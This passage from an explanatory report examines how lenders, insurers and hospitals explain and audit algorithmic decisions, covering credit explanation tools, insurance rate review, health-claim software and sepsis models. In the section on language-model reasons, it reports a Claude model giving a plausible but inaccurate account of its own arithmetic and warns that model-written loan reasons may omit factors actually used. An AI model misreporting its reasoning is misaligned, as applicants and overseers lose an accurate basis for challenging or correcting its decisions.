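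The researchers picked 3,000 credit card applicants whom the boosted model would have refused because it predicted a chance of default above 10%. Five companies' tools and four open-source ones then identified four drivers of each decision. Six of the nine tools used Shapley values, and the other three used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant.

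Nobody knew the true drivers, so the researchers devised two indirect tests of what they called fidelity. The first looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse the other applicant too. The second test improved the four features and recalculated the applicant's chance of default. For comparison, the researchers also ran both tests with four features picked at random. The table gives averages:

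| How the tool chose four features | Similar applicants approved (low is good): complex models | Logistic regression | Refused applicants approved after the improvement (high is good): complex models | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, the LIME tools did little better than chance. The results for the Shapley tools depended heavily on a small decision by the vendor about how to rank features. The four tools that picked the largest Shapley values did well. The other two ranked features by absolute size, so they could list something in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. With these two tools, the complex models approved between 15% and 24% of the similar applicants.

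On the logistic regression, Shapley values did better on the first test and LIME on the second. This may be a practical example of the disagreement Shanklin and colleagues describe, since one test compares the applicant with other people and the other compares the applicant with an improved version of the same person.

Blattner and colleagues also measured consistency, which is how many of the four features two tools had in common for the same applicant. Pairs of tools that used the largest Shapley values shared 2.4 features on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3. Much of the disagreement was over near-duplicates, such as payments 30 and 60 days late. When the researchers grouped features into broader categories, the Shapley tools agreed on 2.3 of four for the complex models. Lenders usually group features similarly in their notices,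 which hides some of the disagreement and some of the detail from applicants.

Naming the features that really drove a refusal did not tell applicants how to get approved. Even with the best tool, improving all four features would have got only 15% of refused applicants approved on the complex models. The researchers also asked companies for a realistic path to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. The suggested paths averaged seven or eight changes for the simple models, but 62 for the boosted trees and 137 for the large neural network, which is too many to list in a letter.

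The study did not cover the notices themselves, because the credit bureau had required the researchers to hide the names of many features, so the companies could not turn the drivers into the reasons an applicant would read. The tests could also show that one tool did better than another, or better than chance, but not that its reasons were correct.

### Newer methods for boosted models

More recent work on boosted credit models focuses on the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov use real applicants who narrowly passed instead of a single invented profile, and break down the gap between those applicants' scores and the refused applicant's. They also change linked items together, because changing utilisation without changing the card balance or the limit would create a credit record that nobody could have.

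In one simulated case, a refused applicant has a recent serious delinquency and 53% card utilisation. When the applicant is compared with a broad group of people who narrowly passed, the largest reason for the refusal is the delinquency. When the applicant is compared with passing applicants who had similar payment problems, whose utilisation averaged 27%, the largest reason is utilisation. The model and the applicant are the same in both comparisons. The broad group seems closer to the commentary's wording, but the narrower one may be more useful to someone who can't undo a missed payment.

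Sudjianto and Burakov also propose a measure for credit analysts, called conditional weight of evidence, which shows how much one item adds once the analyst knows the rest of the file. Suppose people with otherwise identical files have a 10% chance of default, and the applicant's card use raises this to 20%. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, and the measure is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81.

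Printing this number as a reason for refusal would be a mistake. If a file records the same missed payment twice, neither entry adds anything once the analyst has seen the other, so both would get zero even if the missed payment caused the refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov make the same distinction between the measure, which describes what an item reveals about risk, and a notice, which has to explain a difference in scores.

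### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. According to FinRegLab, the 2022 circular also stressed that lenders should validate any secondary tool they use to explain a model. The circular did not specify how to validate the tool or how accurate it had to be.

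On 12 May 2025 the agency withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Lenders must still explain refusals, because the Act and the regulation require it, and the commentary on accurate reasons is still in place. The withdrawal removed the agency's explicit statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, and its advice that lenders check their explanation tools.

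A larger change followed in 2026. Under Regulation B's "effects test", a lender could be liable for disparate impact if it used a neutral-looking criterion that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a final rule of 22 April that removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It kept the notice requirement and the ban on intentional discrimination.

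The notice can't make up for the loss of the effects test because it covers only one applicant. Every reason in it may be accurate even if the model refuses far more people from one group than from another. Finding that pattern requires outcomes for thousands of applicants, and lenders now have less reason under Regulation B to look for it.

A court may strike down the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports two suits against the rule.

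### Reasons written by a language model

MYCIN printed the rules it had run. A language model can write a clear paragraph of reasons in the applicant's own language, but there is no comparable link between those reasons and the computation behind its decision.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of the gap between a model's explanation and its actual calculation. Researchers examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it gave a plausible but inaccurate explanation, describing the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

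A loan notice could have the same gap. The models in *Biases in the Blind Spot* slightly favoured flawless English but rarely mentioned it. If that preference changed a decision, the notice would omit a factor the model had used, one that might be related to the applicant's national origin.

The commentary does not mention language models. It requires the reasons for a loan officer's decision to come from what the officer actually reviewed in the applicant's record, and the reasons for a scoring system's decision to come from the factors actually scored. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but fails a later assessment based on judgement, the reasons must come from the later stage. So if a bank combines a scorecard with a language model and treats the model's reading of an applicant's letter as that kind of assessment, it cannot use the scorecard's simpler reasons to explain a refusal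 at that stage.

Loan officers may misreport their own motives too, and lenders have relied on their explanations for decades. A language model is easier to check in one respect, because a bank can rerun the same case as often as it likes with one detail changed, whereas an officer would remember the first attempt. If the model's stated reason for refusing a loan is that the money was for a holiday, staff can change the purpose to a car repair, or keep the purpose and correct the spelling. They need to run each version several times, since the answers can vary. If changing the purpose makes no difference and correcting the spelling does, the stated reason was wrong. If changing the purpose does alter the decision, the stated reason probably played a part, but details that nobody varied may also have affected the outcome.

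## Reviewing insurance models from outside

State insurance regulators in the United States can examine a whole pricing system, whereas a refusal notice covers only one applicant. An insurer that sells car or home insurance files a rating plan, which explains how it calculates a premium from a customer's details. A reviewer at the state insurance department then checks that the rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The reviewer did not build the plan but can ask the insurer to justify any part of it.

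### Challenging one factor

Suppose that a plan multiplies a base rate of $600 by a factor for each of the customer's attributes, and that a driver is under 25 (factor 2.00), lives in an expensive area (1.20), drives a cheap car to repair (0.90) and went without insurance for part of last year, which insurers call a lapse (1.25). The numbers are invented. The premium is

$$600 \times 2.00 \times 1.20 \times 0.90 \times 1.25 = \$1{,}620.$$

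The lapse costs this driver $324. The reviewer notices that the insurer's own regression model suggested a lapse factor of only 1.10, and wants to know why the plan has 1.25. The insurer replies that drivers with a lapse cost it $687.50 a year in claims, while other drivers cost it $550, and that the ratio is exactly 1.25. So the reviewer requests the same figures by age:

| | Claims cost, under 25 | Claims cost, 25 and over | Share under 25 | Average cost |
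|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | $1,100 | $550 | 25% | $687.50 |
| No lapse | $1,000 | $500 | 10% | $550 |

Within each age group, drivers with a lapse cost only 10% more. The rest of the difference is because a larger share of them are young, and the plan already charges young drivers more. With a factor of 1.10, the premium falls to $1,425.60. Every driver with a lapse pays 12% less, and nobody else's premium changes unless the insurer also raises the base rate.

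The reviewer needed one number from the plan and four averages from the insurer. A judge or the driver would also understand the argument.

### What reviewers request for tree models

Now suppose the insurer prices with gradient-boosted trees, and the model has learned an interaction between lapses and age. A lapse raises the predicted cost of drivers under 25 from $1,000 to $1,500 but leaves the predicted cost of older drivers at $500. The plan has no lapse factor for a reviewer to dispute.

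The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' organisation, lists dozens of items for reviewers to request from insurers in *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), sorted into four levels. Reviewers need level 1 to begin and level 2 to continue with all but the most basic models. They request levels 3 and 4 when earlier answers have not settled their concerns. The NAIC estimates that insurers should already have more than half of the information on file and would need deeper analysis to produce about a quarter of it.

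Several of the level 1 items are tuning settings that the insurer chose before fitting the model: the number of trees, the maximum depth of each tree, the smallest amount of data allowed in a leaf, and the learning rate, which limits how far each new tree can move the prediction. These settings are mostly useful as warnings. If a leaf contains only a handful of policies, its value may be largely the result of one large claim. Depth limits how many attributes a single tree can combine, and the NAIC calls a maximum of eight or more "extremely high". A tree with a depth of eight can have 256 leaves. But two models with identical settings can produce very different premiums for the same driver, so a reviewer can't judge from the settings whether any price is justified.

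A variable importance plot ranks attributes by how much they contributed to the model, which helps a reviewer with little time decide what to look at first. It doesn't show whether an attribute raises or lowers the premium, or for whom. Insurers can also calculate importance in several ways. The guidance also warns that an attribute that ranks low because it overlaps with another may still matter in combination. A lapse that affects the premium only for young drivers could easily rank near the bottom.

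Plots of average effect come closest to replacing the missing factor. The guidance calls for at least one per attribute, with an explanation of why the relationship is reasonable. For a partial dependence plot, the insurer takes a sample of customers, sets everyone's record to "no lapse", averages the predictions, and then repeats this with "lapse". If 20% of the sample are under 25, the two averages are

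$$0.8 \times 500 + 0.2 \times 1{,}000 = 600 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 500 + 0.2 \times 1{,}500 = 700.$$

The plot shows that a lapse raises the cost by 17%, but in the example the effect is zero for most drivers and 50% for the rest. A reviewer who knew to ask could get a separate plot for each age group, but 15 attributes form 105 pairs, and an effect may appear only when three attributes are considered together.

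Partial dependence has a second weakness, which the NAIC also mentions. It treats attributes as independent of each other, so an insurer plotting the effect of driving experience may have to average in predictions for 18-year-olds with 20 years of experience. Accumulated local effects plots largely avoid this by making small changes to records that resemble real ones. Insurers can also submit plots based on Shapley attribution, the method lenders use for refusal notices.

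At level 2, the NAIC suggests getting five to ten sample records with the model's prediction for each. The reviewer then tries to reproduce the predictions from the insurer's documentation. This is a good check that the documentation describes the real model, but a very weak check on anything else, particularly if the insurer picks the records.

The list also includes the model itself, as complete documentation for future audits. An insurer can supply every tree as a diagram or as if-else statements, or provide a table of every possible combination of attributes with its prediction. Each format in principle gives the reviewer the whole model, and the if-else version looks like a rules engine, but a table for 15 attributes with five values each would have about 30 billion rows. The reviewer can use the documentation to recompute any single premium, but it doesn't help them find which premiums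 to check.

Some of the other requests are probably more useful because they deal with results. In a disruption analysis, the insurer reprices its existing customers under the new plan, reports the spread of increases and decreases, and explains the largest ones. A reviewer who saw that many of the steepest increases went to young drivers with a lapse would have found the interaction without reading a tree. The insurer also compares predicted with actual claims on data it did not use to fit the model, because tree models are, in the guidance's words, "notorious for overfitting", or learning quirks of the sample that will not recur.

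The reviewer of a tree model can still learn a good deal, but can no longer pick one number, show that the evidence doesn't support it, and know exactly whose premium will change when the insurer corrects it.

### Filing a table derived from the model

An insurer can avoid much of this by fitting a complex model in-house and filing a simpler plan based on it. The insurer may use the complex model only to help choose which combinations get their own row, or it may group the model's predictions into tiers or convert them into ordinary factors. The customer's premium then comes from a table the reviewer can read.

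The conversion changes prices, though. Suppose that the insurer reads its factors straight off the average effect plots, and that a tenth of drivers in each age group have had a lapse. The lapse factor is 700/600, or about 1.17. The factor for youth comes out at 2.10, and a base rate of $492 makes the table bring in the same total as the model. These are the results before any allowance for expenses:

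| Driver | Share of customers | Model | Factor table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over, no lapse | 72% | $500 | $492 |
| 25 and over, lapse | 8% | $500 | $574 |
| Under 25, no lapse | 18% | $1,000 | $1,033 |
| Under 25, lapse | 2% | $1,500 | $1,205 |

If the model predicts costs correctly, older drivers with a lapse now pay $74 too much, and young drivers with a lapse pay $295 too little. The insurer could fix this by adding one row for young drivers with a lapse. But adding a row for every combination in a model with hundreds of trees would make the table as unreadable as the model.

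The reviewer also loses information, seeing that the lapse factor is 1.17 but not that it averages 0% and 50%. The guidance therefore has a part on the step from model to plan. Under it, reviewers should get the support for every calculation or judgement that connects the model's values with the filed ones, and ask why a plan is coarser or finer than the model behind it. The NAIC considers this especially important when the differences between model and plan fall more heavily on one group of consumers.

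The derived table is still the better thing for a reviewer to examine, because it sets the premium. The insurer should have to justify the table's factors with its claims data, as it would any other factors. Agreement with a more sophisticated model is a much weaker defence, because that model could be wrong too.

### Sharing the reviewers

All this takes people who understand the models, and a state insurance department may have very few. The NAIC began building a shared review service in 2018. According to a draft manual from June 2025 (NAIC, 2025), its staff review a model for free at a state's request and put the report in a database open to regulators in every state that has signed the service's agreement. Some states sign as a precaution, for instance in case their own model expert resigns.

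The manual is largely about rationing:

- Staff normally review only models from the 20 largest insurance groups, and from outside suppliers that operate in at least ten states.
- A state can have two new models reviewed in a calendar month.
- At least four places a month stay open for states that must answer a filing within a legal deadline, often 30 days.
- Reports comparing an insurer's model in one state with its model in another go ahead only if staff are free in the following 30 days.

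Three years after the guidance on tree-based models came out, the checklist of what a state had to collect before asking for a review still covered only generalized linear models. The NAIC planned to add the other model types.

The service also leaves the hardest judgement to the states. Its staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, or analyse whether it correlates with unlawful characteristics or has a disparate impact. This division is sensible because state laws differ, but a department that needs outside help to understand a model may struggle to analyse it for discrimination without help. Sharing reports reduces duplicated work among regulators, but the reports are confidential, so policyholders and consumer groups can't build on them.

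### The 2026 pilot

Rate filings show regulators how an insurer sets prices, but not how it uses models to handle claims, detect fraud or answer customers. In 2026 the NAIC piloted a broader questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, in twelve states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Insurers' trade groups heavily criticized the pilot before it started, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's guide for insurers, says the pilot runs from March to September and warns that some states could make participation compulsory.

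The tool has four parts. An insurer first counts its AI systems and models in each area of business, then describes how it governs them, and may have to give details of its high-risk models and the data they use. Some states attached the questions to an examination they had already planned, and others sent them separately. By August the tool had been renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

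The fifth draft, in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), counts generalized linear models separately from generative AI and from other machine learning. A regulator can therefore see at once whether an insurer relies on the models that are easiest to review. A summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists other additions made after feedback from the pilot, including an explicit request for a model inventory, questions about explainability, and questions about how the insurer oversees models it buys.

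Insurers answer these questions about their procedures themselves. A regulator may even let the company decide how important a model must be before it has to be reported, as long as the company explains the threshold. Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best told the working group in August that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He recommended asking for evidence that oversight had changed something, such as a case where a person overruled the system. The most consistent answer he got from insurers about governance was that a human was in the loop, but he mostly heard this in conversation and had not seen much of it in writing.

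The NAIC timetable called for two more rounds of public comment, then a seventh version for possible adoption at the autumn meeting in Dallas on 14 to 17 November (NAIC, *2026 Fall National Meeting*, 2026). States would not have to use the questionnaire even if it were adopted, because the exhibits are optional. At least one pilot state, Connecticut, also wants binding requirements. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that, under the proposal, insurers would have to keep testing their systems and be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

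### Two contested systems for health claims

Health insurers use software to help decide whether to pay for treatment. Two disputed systems are useful to compare because one applies written rules and the other is a learned model.

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares the code for a test or procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. It flags the claim for denial if the diagnosis is not on the list of those that justify the procedure. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had signed off on such denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents it obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account, describing PxDx as simple sorting technology that speeds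 up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care.

Patients sued Cigna in California, alleging that the company had let an algorithm make a decision their plans reserved for a doctor. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

The other system, nH Predict, came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns. It compares a patient leaving hospital with records of earlier patients and predicts how long the patient will need care, for example in a nursing home. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to stop paying for care that elderly patients' doctors said they still needed. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff and families plan, and that coverage decisions follow the criteria of Medicare,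 the federal health insurance programme for older people. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith.

Both rulings addressed whether the plaintiffs could continue, and neither court had found that the insurer did what they allege. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the families' account but doesn't show that the model caused it.

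The best-known figure in the Minnesota case is a 90% error rate for nH Predict, which the complaint bases on patients winning about nine in ten appeals. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, because the people who appeal are likely to have the strongest cases.

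The readability of the software made little difference to how either dispute began. Cigna's matching list is so simple that patients could have used it to look up the reason for a denial in seconds, but they didn't have access to it. In both cases, the public learned how the system worked from journalists and lawyers, and the central question is whether a qualified person really made the decision. A 1.2-second human review offers little protection, whether the software before it uses hand-coded rules or a learned model.

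The difference between coded rules and a learned model may matter more after a court rules against an insurer. If a court decided that some of Cigna's code pairs were medically wrong, the company could find every affected claim, as the Australian government did with Robodebt's debts. If a court ruled against the use of nH Predict, the affected patients would be harder to identify, because someone would have to establish for each patient what the model predicted, whether staff followed the prediction, and how much care the patient needed.

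### Rerunning the model

So far the comparison has been between learned models and written rules. But much of what insurers and lenders automate used to depend on a person's judgement, and learned models look considerably better when compared with that. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein make this case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018).

They start from the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. An underwriter who charges someone more can give a respectable reason, and may sincerely believe it. Like a loan officer, an underwriter can't repeat a decision with one detail changed, but a model can. A reviewer can remove the lapse from the young driver's record, run the model again, and see the predicted cost fall from $1,500 to $1,000, then do the same for 100,000 customers. Even if a reader can't understand how the model works, the reviewer can measure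 exactly how a changed detail affects its predictions, and a discrimination case often depends on that.

The argument is strong against human discretion, but it doesn't favour learned models over rules engines, which anyone can rerun just as easily and also read. Reading matters because a rerun tests only what the reviewer thought to change. A reviewer who never tests young drivers separately will measure a 17% effect and stop there. Changing a customer's recorded race also reveals nothing if race isn't an input to the model, as it wasn't for the health-cost algorithm that Mullainathan later helped to investigate.

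Kleinberg and colleagues say the benefit depends on what the law makes companies keep and disclose. To rerun past decisions, an investigator needs the version of the model that made them, the inputs it received then, and permission to run as many altered cases as necessary. To find unequal treatment of groups, the investigator also needs outcomes for large numbers of people and some information about which groups they belong to. These records don't show the choices developers made before fitting the model, so Kleinberg and colleagues also want access to the training data and the objective the developers chose.

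Insurance regulators can get part of this. The NAIC suggests requesting a premium calculator, such as a spreadsheet, so that a reviewer can change one attribute and see how the price changes. But it places the calculator at level 3, for filings that have already raised concerns, and notes that the inputs may be unavailable when a model uses credit records or data from a device in the car. There is a good argument for requesting the calculator at the start, because a reviewer can learn much more from an hour with a working one than from a list of tuning settings.

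## Clinical decision support: checking at the bedside and catching silent failure

A physician has perhaps a few seconds to judge an alert on a hospital computer, whereas an insurance reviewer may have a month to question a rating plan. The software that produces these alerts is called clinical decision support. Some of it runs on hand-written rules, and hundreds of US hospitals also use learned models that score each patient's risk. A physician can object to a wrong alert because it appears on the screen, but has nothing to object to when an alert fails to appear. Both kinds of system have missed alerts in this way for years at a time.

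### What a physician can check

An alert rule has a trigger, a condition and a message. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had one for patients on amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that often leaves the thyroid gland underactive. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe how it worked:

- Trigger: someone opens or changes the patient's chart.
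- Condition: the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year and has had no TSH test (a blood test of thyroid function) in the past year.
- Message: consider ordering a TSH test.

A physician who sees the message can check the medication list for the start date and the laboratory results for a recent test. If the patient had the test last month at another clinic, the physician knows why the alert is wrong and can safely ignore it. Like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, this rule doesn't include its medical reason, but a physician can usually supply it.

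A learned risk score gives the physician much less to work with. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. It consists of gradient-boosted trees with 66 features and gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each health system picks the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 41 does not mean a 41% chance of sepsis.

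Suppose the screen shows a score of 41. The physician can check that the entries in the patient's record are right, but not that they should produce a 41 or that a 41 is cause for concern. The physician can still examine the patient, but could have done that without the score. The physician would benefit most from knowing how often alerts at this hospital are right, but nobody can learn that from one patient.

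### Alerts that went quiet

The amiodarone alert stopped working properly in November 2009, and nobody noticed until February 2013, when one of the researchers picked it as an example while demonstrating the hospital's software. It failed to appear for several test patients who had been on the drug for over a year and had never had the blood test.

The researcher and the hospital's rule staff traced the cause to a changed drug code. The record system had identified amiodarone by the code 40 until November 2009, when someone changed it to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40. Staff added the new code the day after the demonstration.

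The fault was hard to see because the number of alerts fell slowly. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. Patients who started the drug after the change had the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them for another year. After that, alerts declined gradually as earlier patients came off the drug and new ones replaced them. Wright and colleagues used the alert's normal volume to estimate that it should have appeared 33,293 times during the faulty period. It appeared 23,519 times, so about 29% of the alerts were missing. Fewer patients than that were affected, since one patient can set off the same alert many times.

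The team then plotted the daily volume of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. An alert for lead tests in two-year-olds, which Massachusetts law requires, had abruptly begun to fire less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued normally. Over 850 days, an estimated 176,708 alerts failed to fire.

Staff were supposed to record every edit in a separate database, which showed no change to the rule since 2006. The researchers found a little-known automatic log in the source code, but a bug made it impossible to put its entries in order. They found the cause by having backup tapes restored from before and after the fault began. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one on sex and one on smoking, without specifying which values should count. The software treated both as false for every child, so the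 rule could never apply. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the change. The researchers suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule.

A program that searched for rules no patient could satisfy would have caught the lead fault on the day of the edit. It would have missed the amiodarone fault because some patients still satisfied that rule. The rule's text had not changed, and a reviewer reading it would have needed to know that the code 40 no longer meant amiodarone to find the fault.

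By contrast, users at the same hospital quickly reported noisy faults. After a software upgrade, the system produced about 1.24 million alerts instead of about 381,000, including recommendations that a healthy two-month-old boy have a mammogram and a cholesterol test. Many users complained immediately. When a drug classification service restarted badly, it listed no drugs in the class that includes aspirin, so the hospital's software advised aspirin-type drugs for heart patients who were already taking them. Users reported this almost immediately too, but finding and fixing the cause took several weeks.

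Relying on complaints, as most hospitals did, therefore catches extra alerts but misses absent ones. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, of whom 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reports on alert performance. The survey was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found the same patterns recurring across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, which involve how records code the way a patient takes a drug.

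Being able to read the rules did little to reveal these faults, but it made them easy to look for. The amiodarone rule has a definite right answer for a made-up patient, so a hospital can create a test patient every night and check that the alert appears. The patient should be created from the current drug list each time, because one left over from 2008 would still carry the old code, 40, and the test would pass despite the fault.

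### The first Epic sepsis model

Nobody can write such a test for a sepsis score, because a made-up patient has no correct score. The only way to check the score is to compare it with what happens to large numbers of real patients.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, so Epic could in principle have printed it as a table of coefficients, but it was proprietary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) states that health systems commonly put sepsis tools into use without testing them on their own patients.

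In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) at the threshold the researchers examined. It still produced alerts for 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and 843 of those alerts, about one in eight, were correct. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified had not already received timely antibiotics, so few of its alerts identified sepsis that physicians had not already acted on.

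Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from how Epic and the Michigan team defined the target. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh does not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. Like the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, the model may have predicted the wrong target reasonably well.

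Wong and colleagues also suggest that using antibiotic orders as a predictor may have contributed to the poor results. A physician who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to help. Anyone reading a written rule such as "if someone has ordered antibiotics, warn of sepsis" would probably have objected at once.

This failure was silent in a different way from the amiodarone fault, because alerts kept arriving in large numbers and a graph of daily volume would have looked normal. The problem extended beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an average AUC of 0.65, although results varied widely between sites.

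### The second version

In 2022, Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees. It is harder to interpret than a regression but better at predicting sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, with the first version running unseen in the background. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Even so, Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the old model, compared with 95 that had the new one.

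The same score meant different things in different places. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
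| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

With these thresholds, a patient scoring 30 would set off an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two sites. A physician who moved from Emory to Michigan and kept the same sense of what counts as a high score would be badly misled.

False alarms are common even when a model discriminates well, because most patients never develop sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version at three hospitals near Boston, where sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without. In 1,000 stays, that means about 20 correct flags and 120 false ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

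Those figures count each hospital stay once, which makes the model look better. A patient who stays five days gets 480 scores, but the usual method keeps only one. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. Nobody at the bedside can do this, since it requires knowing when sepsis will begin. Tuttle and colleagues also judged the model hour by hour, on whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24.

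Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting them for a while after the first. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger early false alarms, and muting alerts after a false alarm also hides the later, correct one. A hospital can therefore make a decent model nearly useless through an alert setting outside the model. However, the Boston hospitals tested the standard version, and Tuttle and colleagues cite another study in which a locally tuned version reached an AUC of 0.84 with a similar method.

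Evaluating a model gets harder once physicians are using it. In the four-site study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a physician to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model was introduced, so the effect was probably small there. The Boston study avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinical staff. Hospitals that want a clean measurement should hide the scores too before they switch the alerts on, because they may not be able to get one afterward.

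### Do explanations expose a bad model?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians could catch a bad model if it came with an explanation. The randomised study included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant saw written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

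Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They saw a model's predictions for six more cases. The model was reasonably accurate in three of these, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model.

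| Change from baseline accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A real benefit is still possible, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave the participants doing worse than with no AI.

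The researchers had tried to make the bias easy to spot. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, mention heatmaps that highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions. A physician looking at a heatmap has to work out what a bright patch of bone implies about the model. Participants could have rejected the sentence "if the patient is 80 or older, suspect pneumonia" much more easily, but they were never shown it.

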